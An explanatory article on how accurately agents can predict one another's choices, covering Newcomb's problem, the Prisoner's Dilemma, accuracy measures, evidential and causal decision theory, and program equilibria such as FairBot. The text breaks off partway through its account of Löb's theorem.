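# How accurately agents can predict each other's choices in strategic settings

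## Games, predictors and how accuracy is measured

Strategic prediction means forecasting what another agent will choose when somebody's gains depend on the forecast. A goalkeeper does this as the penalty taker runs up, and so does a firm that sets its price before it knows a rival's. Game theory and decision theory study idealised versions of these situations, in which the agents may be people, companies or computer programs. The agent that makes the forecast is the predictor, and the agent whose choice it forecasts is the target.

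Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, gave 200 people a choice between taking two boxes, A and B, and taking Box B alone. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Half of the participants read that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held the $3 only if the system had predicted they would take Box B alone. For the other half, a random wheel had determined the contents. Whatever Box B held, taking both boxes paid $1 more. Even so, 41 of the 100 people in the AI group took Box B alone, compared with 26 of the 100 in the wheel group.

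Whether those 41 people chose badly depends partly on how accurately anything could have predicted their choices. The general questions are how accurately one agent can predict another's choice from what it can learn about that agent, and how accurate the prediction must be before the predicted agent should choose differently because of it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Theorists most often study such questions with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried the game on two colleagues in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Four payoffs define the game: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the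 reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector, with T > R > P > S. The usual values, as in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives Row more whatever Column does. The same holds for Column, so two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

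Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player picks an action at random with fixed probabilities. Mixing doesn't help in this game, because against an opponent who cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 4q, which is more for every q. Mixing matters in matching pennies, where each player shows a coin, Row wins if the two coins match and Column wins if they differ. If Column shows heads with probability q, Row wins with probability q by showing heads and 1 − q by showing tails, so Row can benefit from knowing q unless q is one half. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half.

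In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a forecast of the opponent's move has no practical use if that move is fixed, because a player should defect either way. The situation is different when one player's move depends on a forecast of the other's. Suppose Column cooperates exactly when she expects Row to cooperate, and she is always right. Then Row gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and cannot get the 5 that comes from defecting while Column cooperates.

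### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem in which the payoff depends partly on a prediction of the target's choice, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The target may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Beforehand, a predictor with a good record put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The target knows all of this except the forecast.

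| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Target takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Target takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the predictor has predicted, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. But *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright) considers a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, and in that case one-boxers can expect $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over what it is. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) quotes this remark at the start of its attempt to dissolve the puzzle.

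Evidential decision theory evaluates an act A by its expected utility given that one performs it. This is the sum of P(S | A) × u(A, S) over the possible states of the world S, where P(S | A) is the probability of the state given the act and u(A, S) is the utility of the result. One-boxing is evidence that the million is in the box, so with these prizes the theory recommends it even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

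Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, holding fixed what it cannot affect. In place of P(S | A), it uses the unconditional probability of each state the agent cannot influence. If the target assigns probability p to the million being there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so two-boxing is better for every p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts efficacious acts with merely auspicious ones. In Nozick's example, a man may have inherited a disease correlated with academic leanings. He would be foolish to give up an academic career just to get evidence that he does not have the disease, since his choice cannot change who his father was. A causal decision theorist can still accept that becoming a one-boxer before the forecast is beneficial, because the disposition can then influence the forecast.

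The same disagreement arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players are psychological twins who think alike and know it. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because joint cooperation yields 3 and joint defection yields 1, while causal decision theory takes the twin's move as given and recommends defecting. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two problems are the same. In his version, each prisoner receives a million if and only if the other declines a thousand, so each faces Newcomb's problem with the other's choice serving as the forecast. Lewis, a two-boxer, also noted that the forecast can come before, during or after the choice, provided the choice has no effect on it.

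### What a predictor has to go on

If the target is a computer program, the predictor may have its source code, as in program games, where players submit programs that read one another. The predictor can then try to prove what the target will do. Alternatively, it may have a copy of the target that it can run. Lewis thought simulation was the predictive process "par excellence". In a simulation, the predictor puts a replica of the target in a replica of the target's predicament and sees what it does. The replica could be an atom-by-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer.

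Often the predictor has neither a copy of the target nor its code, and has only some measure of how similar the target is to an agent it knows better, usually itself. Lewis's fellow prisoner is a replica in this loose sense, and probably a poor one, but even a poor replica may have some predictive power. A record of past choices can also help, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player remembers what the other did.

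Finally, the predictor may measure the target's state before the target acts. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) imagines a facility where a predictor examines each participant before filling the boxes. It may measure height, weight and head size, or collect more detailed information about the brain, and it may also have the participant's history, such as age and grades in past courses. Participants then go to another room with pencil and paper, where they have all the time they need and are free to change their minds. Even an exact examination therefore records participants before they have finished deciding.

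### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure of success is the hit rate, the share of choices that the predictor gets right. It means little without the base rate, which is how often each choice occurs in the population. If 100 people face Newcomb's problem, and 20 take one box and 80 take both, a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everybody has a hit rate of 80% without studying any of them. The hit rate of a predictor that interviews each person first should be compared with that 80%.

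| | Always forecasts two boxes | Interviews each person |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers forecast correctly | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Two-boxers forecast correctly | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 76% |
| Informedness | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.80 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.55 |
| Brier score, if each gives its best probabilities | 0.160 | 0.126 |

The predictor that never looks at anyone has the higher hit rate, but its forecasts don't help tell a one-boxer from a two-boxer. Informedness measures how well a predictor does this. With two options, it is the hit rate among those who choose one option plus the hit rate among those who choose the other, minus one. A predictor that always names the more common choice scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, whatever the base rate. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a negative score means that reversing the forecasts would improve the score. Powers, who devised the measure, explains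 it in *Evaluation* (2020) using a bookmaker who offers fair odds, so that a guesser breaks even in the long run and only a bettor with real information profits. The hit rate, by contrast, is an average of the two groups' rates weighted by group size (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.76 for the interviewer), so it changes with the population even when the predictor's skill stays the same.

Naito and Shirado set their "AI system" to forecast one-boxing for every participant, so its hit rate was 41 per cent, the share who one-boxed, and its informedness was zero. In a later study, they repeated the choice over five rounds and told participants the result each time. The system always forecast one box for about half of the 201 participants and two boxes for the rest. The overall hit rate rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, although the forecasts never changed, because participants in the two-box group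 increasingly took both boxes. Informedness stayed at zero within each group, but pooling the groups would give a value above zero because the forecasts had influenced the choices, so a good score is evidence of predictive skill only when the forecasts have not had such an influence.

"Right 90 per cent of the time" is also ambiguous because it could refer to the share of people making a choice who were forecast to make it, or the share of people forecast to make a choice who do make it. The interviewer in the table correctly forecasts 80 per cent of the one-boxers, but of the 36 people forecast to take one box, only 16 (44 per cent) do. The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that these two proportions can differ, and Schmidtz and Wright note that the standard argument for one-boxing needs the first, the probability of the forecast given the choice. Neal therefore requires the same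 accuracy, R, among one-boxers as among two-boxers. The hit rate is then R at any base rate, and informedness is 2R − 1. Lewis allowed accuracy to differ between the two groups and took the plain average of the two rates. This average equals (1 + informedness)/2, so it carries the same information as informedness.

R is a frequency that an outside observer could compile from past cases. Neal adds that a target can rely on it only if the target has no private knowledge that bears on whether the forecast is right this time. A participant who hated a course in decision theory, or who is initially inclined to take one box, might have reason to doubt that R applies to their own case.

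When a predictor gives probabilities instead of naming a choice, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an option and what happened, counting 1 if the target took the option and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Without interviews, the best forecast for the 100 invented people is a 20 per cent chance of one-boxing for each. The interviewer gets a better score by saying 44 per cent for the 36 it suspects of one-boxing and 6 per cent for the other 64. It would get its highest hit rate by ignoring the interviews and predicting two-boxing for everyone, because most of the suspected one-boxers also take both boxes.

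### A choice, the odds behind it, or the result

Some targets choose at random. If a target takes one box with probability q and the predictor gives that choice a probability of f, the expected Brier score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). A predictor that knows q can bring the first term to zero, but it cannot reduce the second unless it can foresee the random draw. For a player who mixes half and half in matching pennies, the second term is 0.25, so a predictor that knows the strategy gets the same score, and the same hit rate of one half, as one that knows nothing and states 0.5. A low hit rate alone therefore does not show whether a predictor misjudged the probabilities behind a choice or only failed to predict the choice itself.

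Sometimes a predictor needs to know only the combined result of other people's choices. A voter who wants to know whether one more vote would decide an election needs to predict how many other people will vote, and mistakes about individuals don't matter if they cancel out.

In repeated games, a predictor can get every move right without knowing the target's strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a player who always defects with one who defects unless the opponent cooperated in, say, round 15. Against an opponent who never cooperates, both players defect in every round. Someone who predicts this will be right every time about both, but won't discover that their strategies differ unless an opponent cooperates in round 15.

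## How accurate a predictor must be to change the best choice

### The threshold in Newcomb's problem

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right with probability p, whichever option the target takes. A one-boxer then finds the million with probability p, which is worth $1,000,000p on average. A two-boxer always gets the $1,000 and finds the million only when the predictor has made a mistake, which comes to $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − p). One-boxing has the higher expected value when

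1,000,000p > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p),

that is, when p > (1 + 1,000/1,000,000)/2 = 0.5005. At p = 0.5006, one-boxing is worth $500,600 and two-boxing $500,400. At p = 0.5004 the two figures change places. For evidential decision theory, then, a predictor needs to beat a coin toss by only a little over five forecasts in 10,000.

The threshold is so low because the uncertain prize is a thousand times the certain one. If r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, the threshold is (1 + r)/2. In Naito and Shirado's experiment, the prizes were $1 and $3, so r is one third and the predictor would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Strictly, r is the ratio of how much the target values each prize, and Lewis noted that it may be somewhat higher if extra money matters less to people the more they have. For a target with $10,000 whose utility is the logarithm of total wealth,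 the threshold rises only to about 0.505.

A predictor may be better at recognising one-boxers than two-boxers, or the reverse. Let a be the probability that it forecasts one box for a target who takes one, and b the probability that it forecasts two for a target who takes both. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000a and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − b), so one-boxing is better when

a + b − 1 > 0.001.

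The left-hand side of the condition is the predictor's informedness. The hit rate does not appear in the condition, and it can be misleading. The table shows this by comparing three predictors in a population where 70 per cent of people take one box.

| Predictor | a | b | Hit rate | Informedness | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses one box | 1 | 0 | 70% | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
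| Equally good on both groups | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% | 0.40 | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| Hardly ever guesses one box | 0.02 | 0.99 | 31% | 0.01 | $20,000 | $11,000 |

The predictor that always guesses one box is right 70 per cent of the time, far above the threshold of 0.5005, but it gives nobody a reason to one-box. It fills the opaque box for everyone, so taking both boxes adds $1,000. The predictor in the last row is wrong about most people, but a one-boxer has a 2 per cent chance of finding the million, compared with 1 per cent for a two-boxer, and with these prizes that difference is enough to favour one-boxing.

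### Matching choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player's move takes the place of the forecast. Suppose the players' choices match with probability p, whichever move a player makes. Cooperating yields R if they match and S if they don't, while defecting yields P if they match and T if they don't. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when

pR + (1 − p)S > pP + (1 − p)T,

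which rearranges to p > (T − S)/((T − S) + (R − P)). With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 5/(5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 0.714. At p = 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. At p = 0.6, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6. A player who expects a match two times in three should therefore defect, according to evidential and causal decision theory alike.

A match rate for a whole population can be misleading here too. If 80 per cent of players cooperate, someone who always cooperates will match 80 per cent of their partners, which is more than 5/7. But each of those partners gets 3 by cooperating and would have got 5 by defecting.

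With these payoffs, the best choice depends on more than informedness, whereas in Newcomb's problem informedness alone determines it. Suppose Column cooperates with probability 0.9 if Row cooperates and 0.5 if Row defects. Row can then expect 2.7 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. If the two probabilities are instead 0.5 and 0.1, informedness, the gap between them, is still 0.4, but Row can expect 1.5 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. The best choice changes because defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector, whereas the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem is the same whatever the opaque box holds. The thresholds are also different for a similarity score that measures something other than the chance of a match.

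Lewis chose payoffs that avoid this complication. With T = $1,001,000, R = $1,000,000, P = $1,000 and S = 0, the formula gives 0.5005, the same as in Newcomb's problem. To show that the two problems are the same, he had to explain how the other prisoner's choice can take the place of a prediction.

Lewis first observes that nobody has to make a prediction, even in Newcomb's problem. A machine could pay out the million based on the result of a process that would have justified a prediction, even if nobody ever thought of it that way. One such process is to put a replica of the target in the same situation. The replica can be a poor one, because the process has to be right only slightly more than half the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other prisoner is such a replica, so his choice can serve as the prediction.

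How many real Prisoner's Dilemmas this covers depends on the threshold. Lewis conceded that if the prisoners are too unlike, or tend to choose at random, or if r is high, defecting is rational on both conceptions of rationality. He would still call such a case a version of Newcomb's problem, though not a puzzling one. Each of two strangers may well put the chance that the other will choose the same way above 0.5005, but 5/7 is a much higher threshold, so with the usual payoffs the dispute between the theories arises mainly for players who have good reason to think they are alike. It may also arise for only one of the two, since each prisoner relies on their own estimate.

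### Two meanings of "reliable"

All of these calculations use the probability of the forecast given the choice. "Reliable" may instead refer to the probability of the choice given the forecast. Schmidtz and Wright report that Levi proved in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975) that one of these probabilities can be 0.9 without the other being 0.9. The difference can be large enough to reverse the evidential recommendation, as can happen with a million people and a predictor that very rarely forecasts one-boxing.

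| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people forecast to take one box | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 999,900 people forecast to take both | 99,990 | 899,910 | 90% |
| Average winnings | $899 | $1,011 | |

This predictor's forecasts come true 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice it predicts, but only 90 of the 100,080 one-boxers find the million. Informedness is about 0.0009, just below the threshold, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes.

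One-boxing can also have the higher average payoff when most one-box forecasts are wrong. Suppose a predictor recognises 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers, but only 100 people in 10,000 are one-boxers. It correctly forecasts one box for 90 of them and wrongly forecasts it for 990 of the two-boxers, so only 8 per cent of its one-box forecasts come true. One-boxers still average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. A target who knows how often each forecast comes true therefore can't tell which option the evidential theory favours without also knowing how often the predictor makes each forecast.

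### The causal reply

Lewis derived the 0.5005 threshold but did not think anyone should act on it. In his view, a target should take the thousand however accurate the predictor is, because taking it cannot change whether the million is there. Causal decision theory has a threshold for how much the choice influences whether the million is there. Suppose taking one box rather than both would raise the probability that the million is there by d. One-boxing then gains an expected $1,000,000d and costs $1,000, so it is better when d exceeds 0.001. This is the same number as the evidential threshold for informedness, but in Newcomb's problem d is zero by stipulation, whatever the predictor's informedness.

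Schmidtz and Wright illustrate the reply with a hypothesis they name after Fisher, that a defective gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer. If this were true, smokers would get cancer more often, but quitting would protect nobody, and a person who enjoyed smoking would have no medical reason to stop, however strong the correlation. Smoking does in fact cause cancer, so the same statistics are an excellent reason to stop.

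Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 shows that 31 per cent of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards one box, and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* puts two-boxers at 39 per cent. Among the 48 decision theorists, 21 per cent favoured one box and 73 per cent two. An earlier PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers found 21 per cent for one box and 31 per cent for two, with almost half giving some other answer. The question in these surveys was just "one box or two boxes?", with no accuracy given for the predictor, so the results don't show whether anybody would switch at a particular level of accuracy.

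The most familiar answer to the causal reply is that one-boxers end up richer. Schmidtz and Wright would take one box for this reason if all they knew was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers roughly $100,000. They would take both if they knew that their choice did not affect the contents, or if the opaque box became transparent. A causal decision theorist can explain the difference in wealth without giving up two-boxing. The predictor offers one-boxers a full box and two-boxers an empty one, and anyone who leaves the $1,000 is $1,000 poorer than if they had taken it.

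Leslie (1991) answered Lewis by questioning whether causation is what matters. He imagines a perfect double of himself in another half of the universe. If Leslie wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone in the right way here, because the double must throw one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is as good as real causation for getting things done. His case depends on the double being perfect. A replica that acts as he does only 51 per cent of the time would not ensure that the bird is killed, although evidential decision theory would treat it as accurate enough for Newcomb's problem.

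Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that the standard case for two-boxing misunderstands what a decision is. They say a coherent decision extends over time, as a golf swing includes the follow-through after the ball is hit. It also has to fit the player's other psychological states, which ties the choice and the forecast to a common cause. But a two-boxer can accept this, since Fisher's smoking gene is also a common cause. The argument also needs the claim that a player cannot coherently hold the states that lead to a one-box forecast and then take both boxes. This psychological claim is more plausible for a player with a settled plan than for one who changes their mind at the last moment.

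### The perfect predictor

If the predictor cannot be wrong, two of the four outcomes are impossible: taking both boxes and finding the million, and taking one box and finding it empty. The remaining choice appears to be between $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. The dominance argument compares the payoffs of the two options with the contents held fixed, so each comparison includes an outcome that cannot occur.

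According to *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Nozick defended one-boxing when the predictor never errs, though he otherwise leaned towards taking both boxes. This combination is uncomfortable because it implies that a target should take both boxes if the predictor errs once in a billion cases, but only one if it never errs. In the evidential calculation, the advantage of one-boxing grows smoothly between these two cases, from $998,999.998 to $999,000. *Two-boxing is irrational* likewise argues for one-boxing when the predictor is "(nearly) infallible".

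Lewis avoids the jump in the opposite way, by recommending defection however certain two prisoners are that they will decide alike. This is easier to accept if "perfect" means that the predictor has never yet been wrong. The target may still be able to prove such a predictor wrong now, and if so, the dominance argument applies as before. If "perfect" means that the predictor cannot be wrong, then no two-boxer can find the million, and it is unclear in what sense, if any, the target could have had $1,001,000.

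### Whether the source of the accuracy matters

Two predictors can reach the same accuracy in very different ways. If half the population gambles, 80 per cent of gamblers take both boxes, and 80 per cent of everyone else takes one, then a predictor that knows only who gambles will be right about 80 per cent of one-boxers and 80 per cent of two-boxers. Its informedness is 0.6, and for a target who knows nothing more, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000.

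Suppose the target gambles and knows how the predictor works. She can infer that the opaque box is empty, so one-boxing gets her nothing and two-boxing gets her $1,000. A non-gambler with the same knowledge can infer that the box is full and can gain an extra $1,000 by taking both. Evidential decision theory agrees with causal decision theory that each should take both boxes, because once they take their own profile into account, their choice gives them no further evidence about the forecast. The predictor is still as accurate over the whole population, but that accuracy is irrelevant to anyone who knows what the predictor knows.

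Self-knowledge is less likely to remove the correlation between choice and prediction when the predictor accurately simulates the target. A faithful copy of the target's deliberation takes the same self-knowledge into account, so her final choice is still evidence about what the copy chose. For the evidential theorist, the source of the predictor's accuracy therefore matters only because it determines how much of the correlation remains after the target has considered everything she knows about herself.

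A simulation can also give a causal decision theorist a reason to one-box. If the target cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulated copy, then as far as she knows, her choice might decide what goes into the box. Let s be the probability that she is the copy, and suppose she cares about the original's winnings either way. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is the copy and costs $1,000 if she isn't, so it is better when s exceeds 1,000/1,001,000, just under one in a thousand. A predictor that only looks up whether she gambles doesn't give her this reason, because it makes no copy of her.

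Some theorists think that simulation matters even for a target who is sure of being the original. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) represents the decision-maker as a computation and allows for other processes correlated with it. Under this theory, an agent should one-box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In Solomon's Problem, where an act and a misfortune have a common cause much as in the smoking case, the theory gives the same answer as causal decision theory. The reasoning, according to the Alignment Forum's article *Newcomb's problem*, is that the output of the target's algorithm is a logical fact that affects both the prediction and the decision. A gene that causes smoking and cancer does not depend on any such output, so correlation through a gene gives no reason to abstain.

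This position fits many people's reactions to the examples better than either older theory. A causal decision theorist can still object that the target has no more power over a fact of logic than over the contents of a closed box. The position also needs a way to tell which predictors depend on the target's algorithm. An exact simulation does and a gene doesn't, but a detailed psychological profile could be classified either way.

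### One problem or two games

*What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?* maintains that accuracy is irrelevant because Newcomb's problem mixes up two different games, and Wolpert and Benford repeated the claim in the published version, *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox* (2013). Their starting point is that there are two ways to write the joint probability of a choice and a forecast:

P(choice, forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

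P(choice, forecast) = P(choice | forecast) × P(forecast)

One hypothetical player, Fearful, believes that the predictor sets P(forecast | choice) and that he himself sets P(choice). If the predictor is perfect, Fearful does best by taking one box. Another player, Realist, believes that the predictor sets P(forecast) and that he himself sets P(choice | forecast). Realist can't see the forecast, so he makes his choice independent of it and does best by taking both boxes.

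Wolpert and Benford then prove that the two sets of beliefs conflict. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and the target takes one box with a probability z that is neither 0 nor 1. When the forecast is two boxes, the odds that the target takes both are α(1 − z) to (1 − α)z. When the forecast is one box, they are (1 − α)(1 − z) to αz. If the choice is independent of the forecast, these odds must be equal, which requires α² = (1 − α)², so α = 1/2. So if the target chooses at random, independently of the forecast, the predictor can't do better than chance. Wolpert and Benford call the assumption of perfect prediction "a red herring" because the conflict arises for every α above one half.

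The proof is correct, but the best choice still depends on the predictor's accuracy, α, even in Fearful's game. At α = 0.5003, one-boxing is worth $500,300 and two-boxing $500,700, so Fearful should take both boxes.

Realist also poorly represents a two-boxer such as Lewis, who accepts that choice and forecast may be highly correlated. The natural explanation is a common cause, the target's state of mind on Friday, which affects both the forecast made that day and the choice made on Monday. This structure has three variables, but Wolpert and Benford consider only two. Specifying it in full removes any doubt about which game is being played, but evidential and causal decision theory still give different answers.

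Wolpert and Benford consider it a strength that their analysis stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice, even if the algorithm simply observes what the target did. But if the predictor fills the box after seeing the choice, the choice influences the contents, and causal decision theory recommends one-boxing. They treat this case like the original because their mathematics leaves out the direction of influence, which two-boxers consider decisive.

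### Doubt about the order of moves

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, reintroduces the possibility that the target's choice influences what is in the opaque box. A "superior being" who wants only to be right first puts either the million or nothing in the box. The target then chooses without having seen this move, but believes that with probability q the being will be able to see the choice and change the contents before the box is opened.

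Weber solves the game backwards. If the being gets a second move, which happens with probability q, it will leave the million for a one-boxer and nothing for a two-boxer. If it doesn't, the box keeps its original contents whichever option the target chooses. One-boxing therefore gains the target an expected $1,000,000q and costs $1,000, so it is the better choice when q is at least 0.001. The target never gains by randomising, because the being responds by leaving the box empty when it moves again.

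The being can also work this out if it knows q and knows that the target is maximising expected winnings. If q is 0.0005, it predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, and the target gets $1,000. If q is 0.002, it predicts one-boxing and the target gets $1,000,000. The being is always right in both cases, so its accuracy cannot explain why the target should choose differently. Weber's result requires that the being can reproduce the target's reasoning, and it does not hold for some targets who like risk.

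Weber's model resolves less of Newcomb's problem than it appears to. The problem stipulates that the box's contents are already fixed, so q is zero, and at q = 0 Weber's target takes both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends. The model is more useful as an account of people who do not fully believe the stipulation. If they suspect there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the contents could still change, one-boxing is their best choice even by causal standards, and a predictor with an astonishing record is likely to make them suspect this.

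Two experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* are consistent with this account. Participants imagined a game show that offered them $1,000. A machine that had made two million predictions without an error had already sent $1 million to their bank account if it had predicted they would refuse the offer. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 participants (85 per cent) refused the $1,000, which amounts to one-boxing. In the second, the researchers kept the machine's record the same but added a sentence explaining that it worked from information it had collected before the show. They also asked participants what they would receive if the machine was wrong, whereas in the first experiment they had asked only about correct predictions. This time, 31 of 92 (34 per cent) refused.

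The paper suggests that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as causal, and that the extra questions reminded participants that the money was either in the account or not. It considers the added sentence a less likely explanation. In 1992 the psychologists Shafir and Tversky described a program that predicted choices from an existing database, and 65 per cent of their 40 participants still took one box. The two newer experiments do not isolate the cause, because the researchers changed the story and the questions together and also recruited through a different website. Each experiment excluded about 71 per cent of its participants, mostly for failing attention checks or misunderstanding one of the scenarios, so the results come from an unusually careful minority.

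## Predicting an agent by proving facts about its source code

In a program game, each of two players submits a program to play a game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program reads the source code of both programs and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs for that pair of actions. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same. Each program is both a predictor and a target, so what one does may depend on what the other can prove about it.

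Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" in a paper of the same name. He started from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that one can compare with other files. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea back further. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 showed that programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Ariel Rubinstein showed it again in 1998.

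### Cooperating only with exact copies

All four used essentially the same program, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate, and with the usual payoffs each player gets 3. If Row submits anything else, the texts differ and Column's CliqueBot defects. Row then gets 1 if the new program defects or 0 if it cooperates, so Row cannot gain by switching. Defection still gives a higher payoff against any fixed action, but Column's action now depends on which program Row submits. Because this dependence is causal, even a causal decision theorist can recommend CliqueBot to a player who expects the other to submit it.

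Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program equilibria, similar to the one for repeated games. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, states it for any finite two-player game. If a pair of mixed strategies gives each player more than the other could hold them down to, some program equilibrium has the same expected payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either player can hold the other down to 1 by defecting, so any pair of strategies that gives both players an expected payoff above 1 qualifies. For example, Row's program could always cooperate while Column's cooperates two times in three, for average payoffs of 2 and 3.67. Each program would check that the other has exactly the agreed text and defect if it doesn't. Row does worse than under mutual cooperation but can't gain by switching programs. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium,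 so the theorem shows which outcomes are possible when programs can read each other's code, but not which one to expect.

These equilibria require the players to submit exactly the right text. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that changing a single comment breaks the equilibrium. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. If Row adds one to CliqueBot, the two programs still follow the same rule, but their texts differ, so both defect and each player gets 1. The same happens if one player writes the program in Python and the other in C++. A player could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very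 brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's code instead of comparing its text.

### Cooperating on proof

An agent can also avoid depending on the exact text of its opponent's code by proving something about what the code does. FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev devised and Barasz and colleagues published, cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs because any program can be encoded as a number.

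FairBot searches for proofs of any length, and no real program can always determine whether one exists. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version that can run. It checks every possible proof of up to k characters and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate. If the opponent always cooperates, a short proof follows directly from the opponent's code, and DupocBot finds it unless k is tiny, such as ten characters. If the opponent always defects, the statement that it cooperates is false, so DupocBot finds no proof at any k and defects.

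This last step assumes that the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Soundness also makes DupocBot unexploitable. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it never gets the payoff of 0 for cooperating with a defector, even against a program that nobody had thought of when DupocBot was written.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

FairBot's behaviour against another FairBot is harder to work out. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require proving that the other can prove that the first will cooperate, and so on forever. On this reasoning, both proof searches fail and both programs defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the bounded version of FairBot would do against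 itself. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent predicted defection.

Both programs cooperate. Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and write □C for "C has a proof in PA". FairBot is programmed to cooperate if such a proof exists, so PA can prove □C → C from the code. By Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, if PA proves □C → C, then PA also proves C. A proof of C therefore exists, so both FairBots cooperate.

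Löb showed that PA can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the implication seems harmless for any statement. PA can prove the implication for C because FairBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof of cooperation.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians have a standard method to construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then C". The argument then has four steps.

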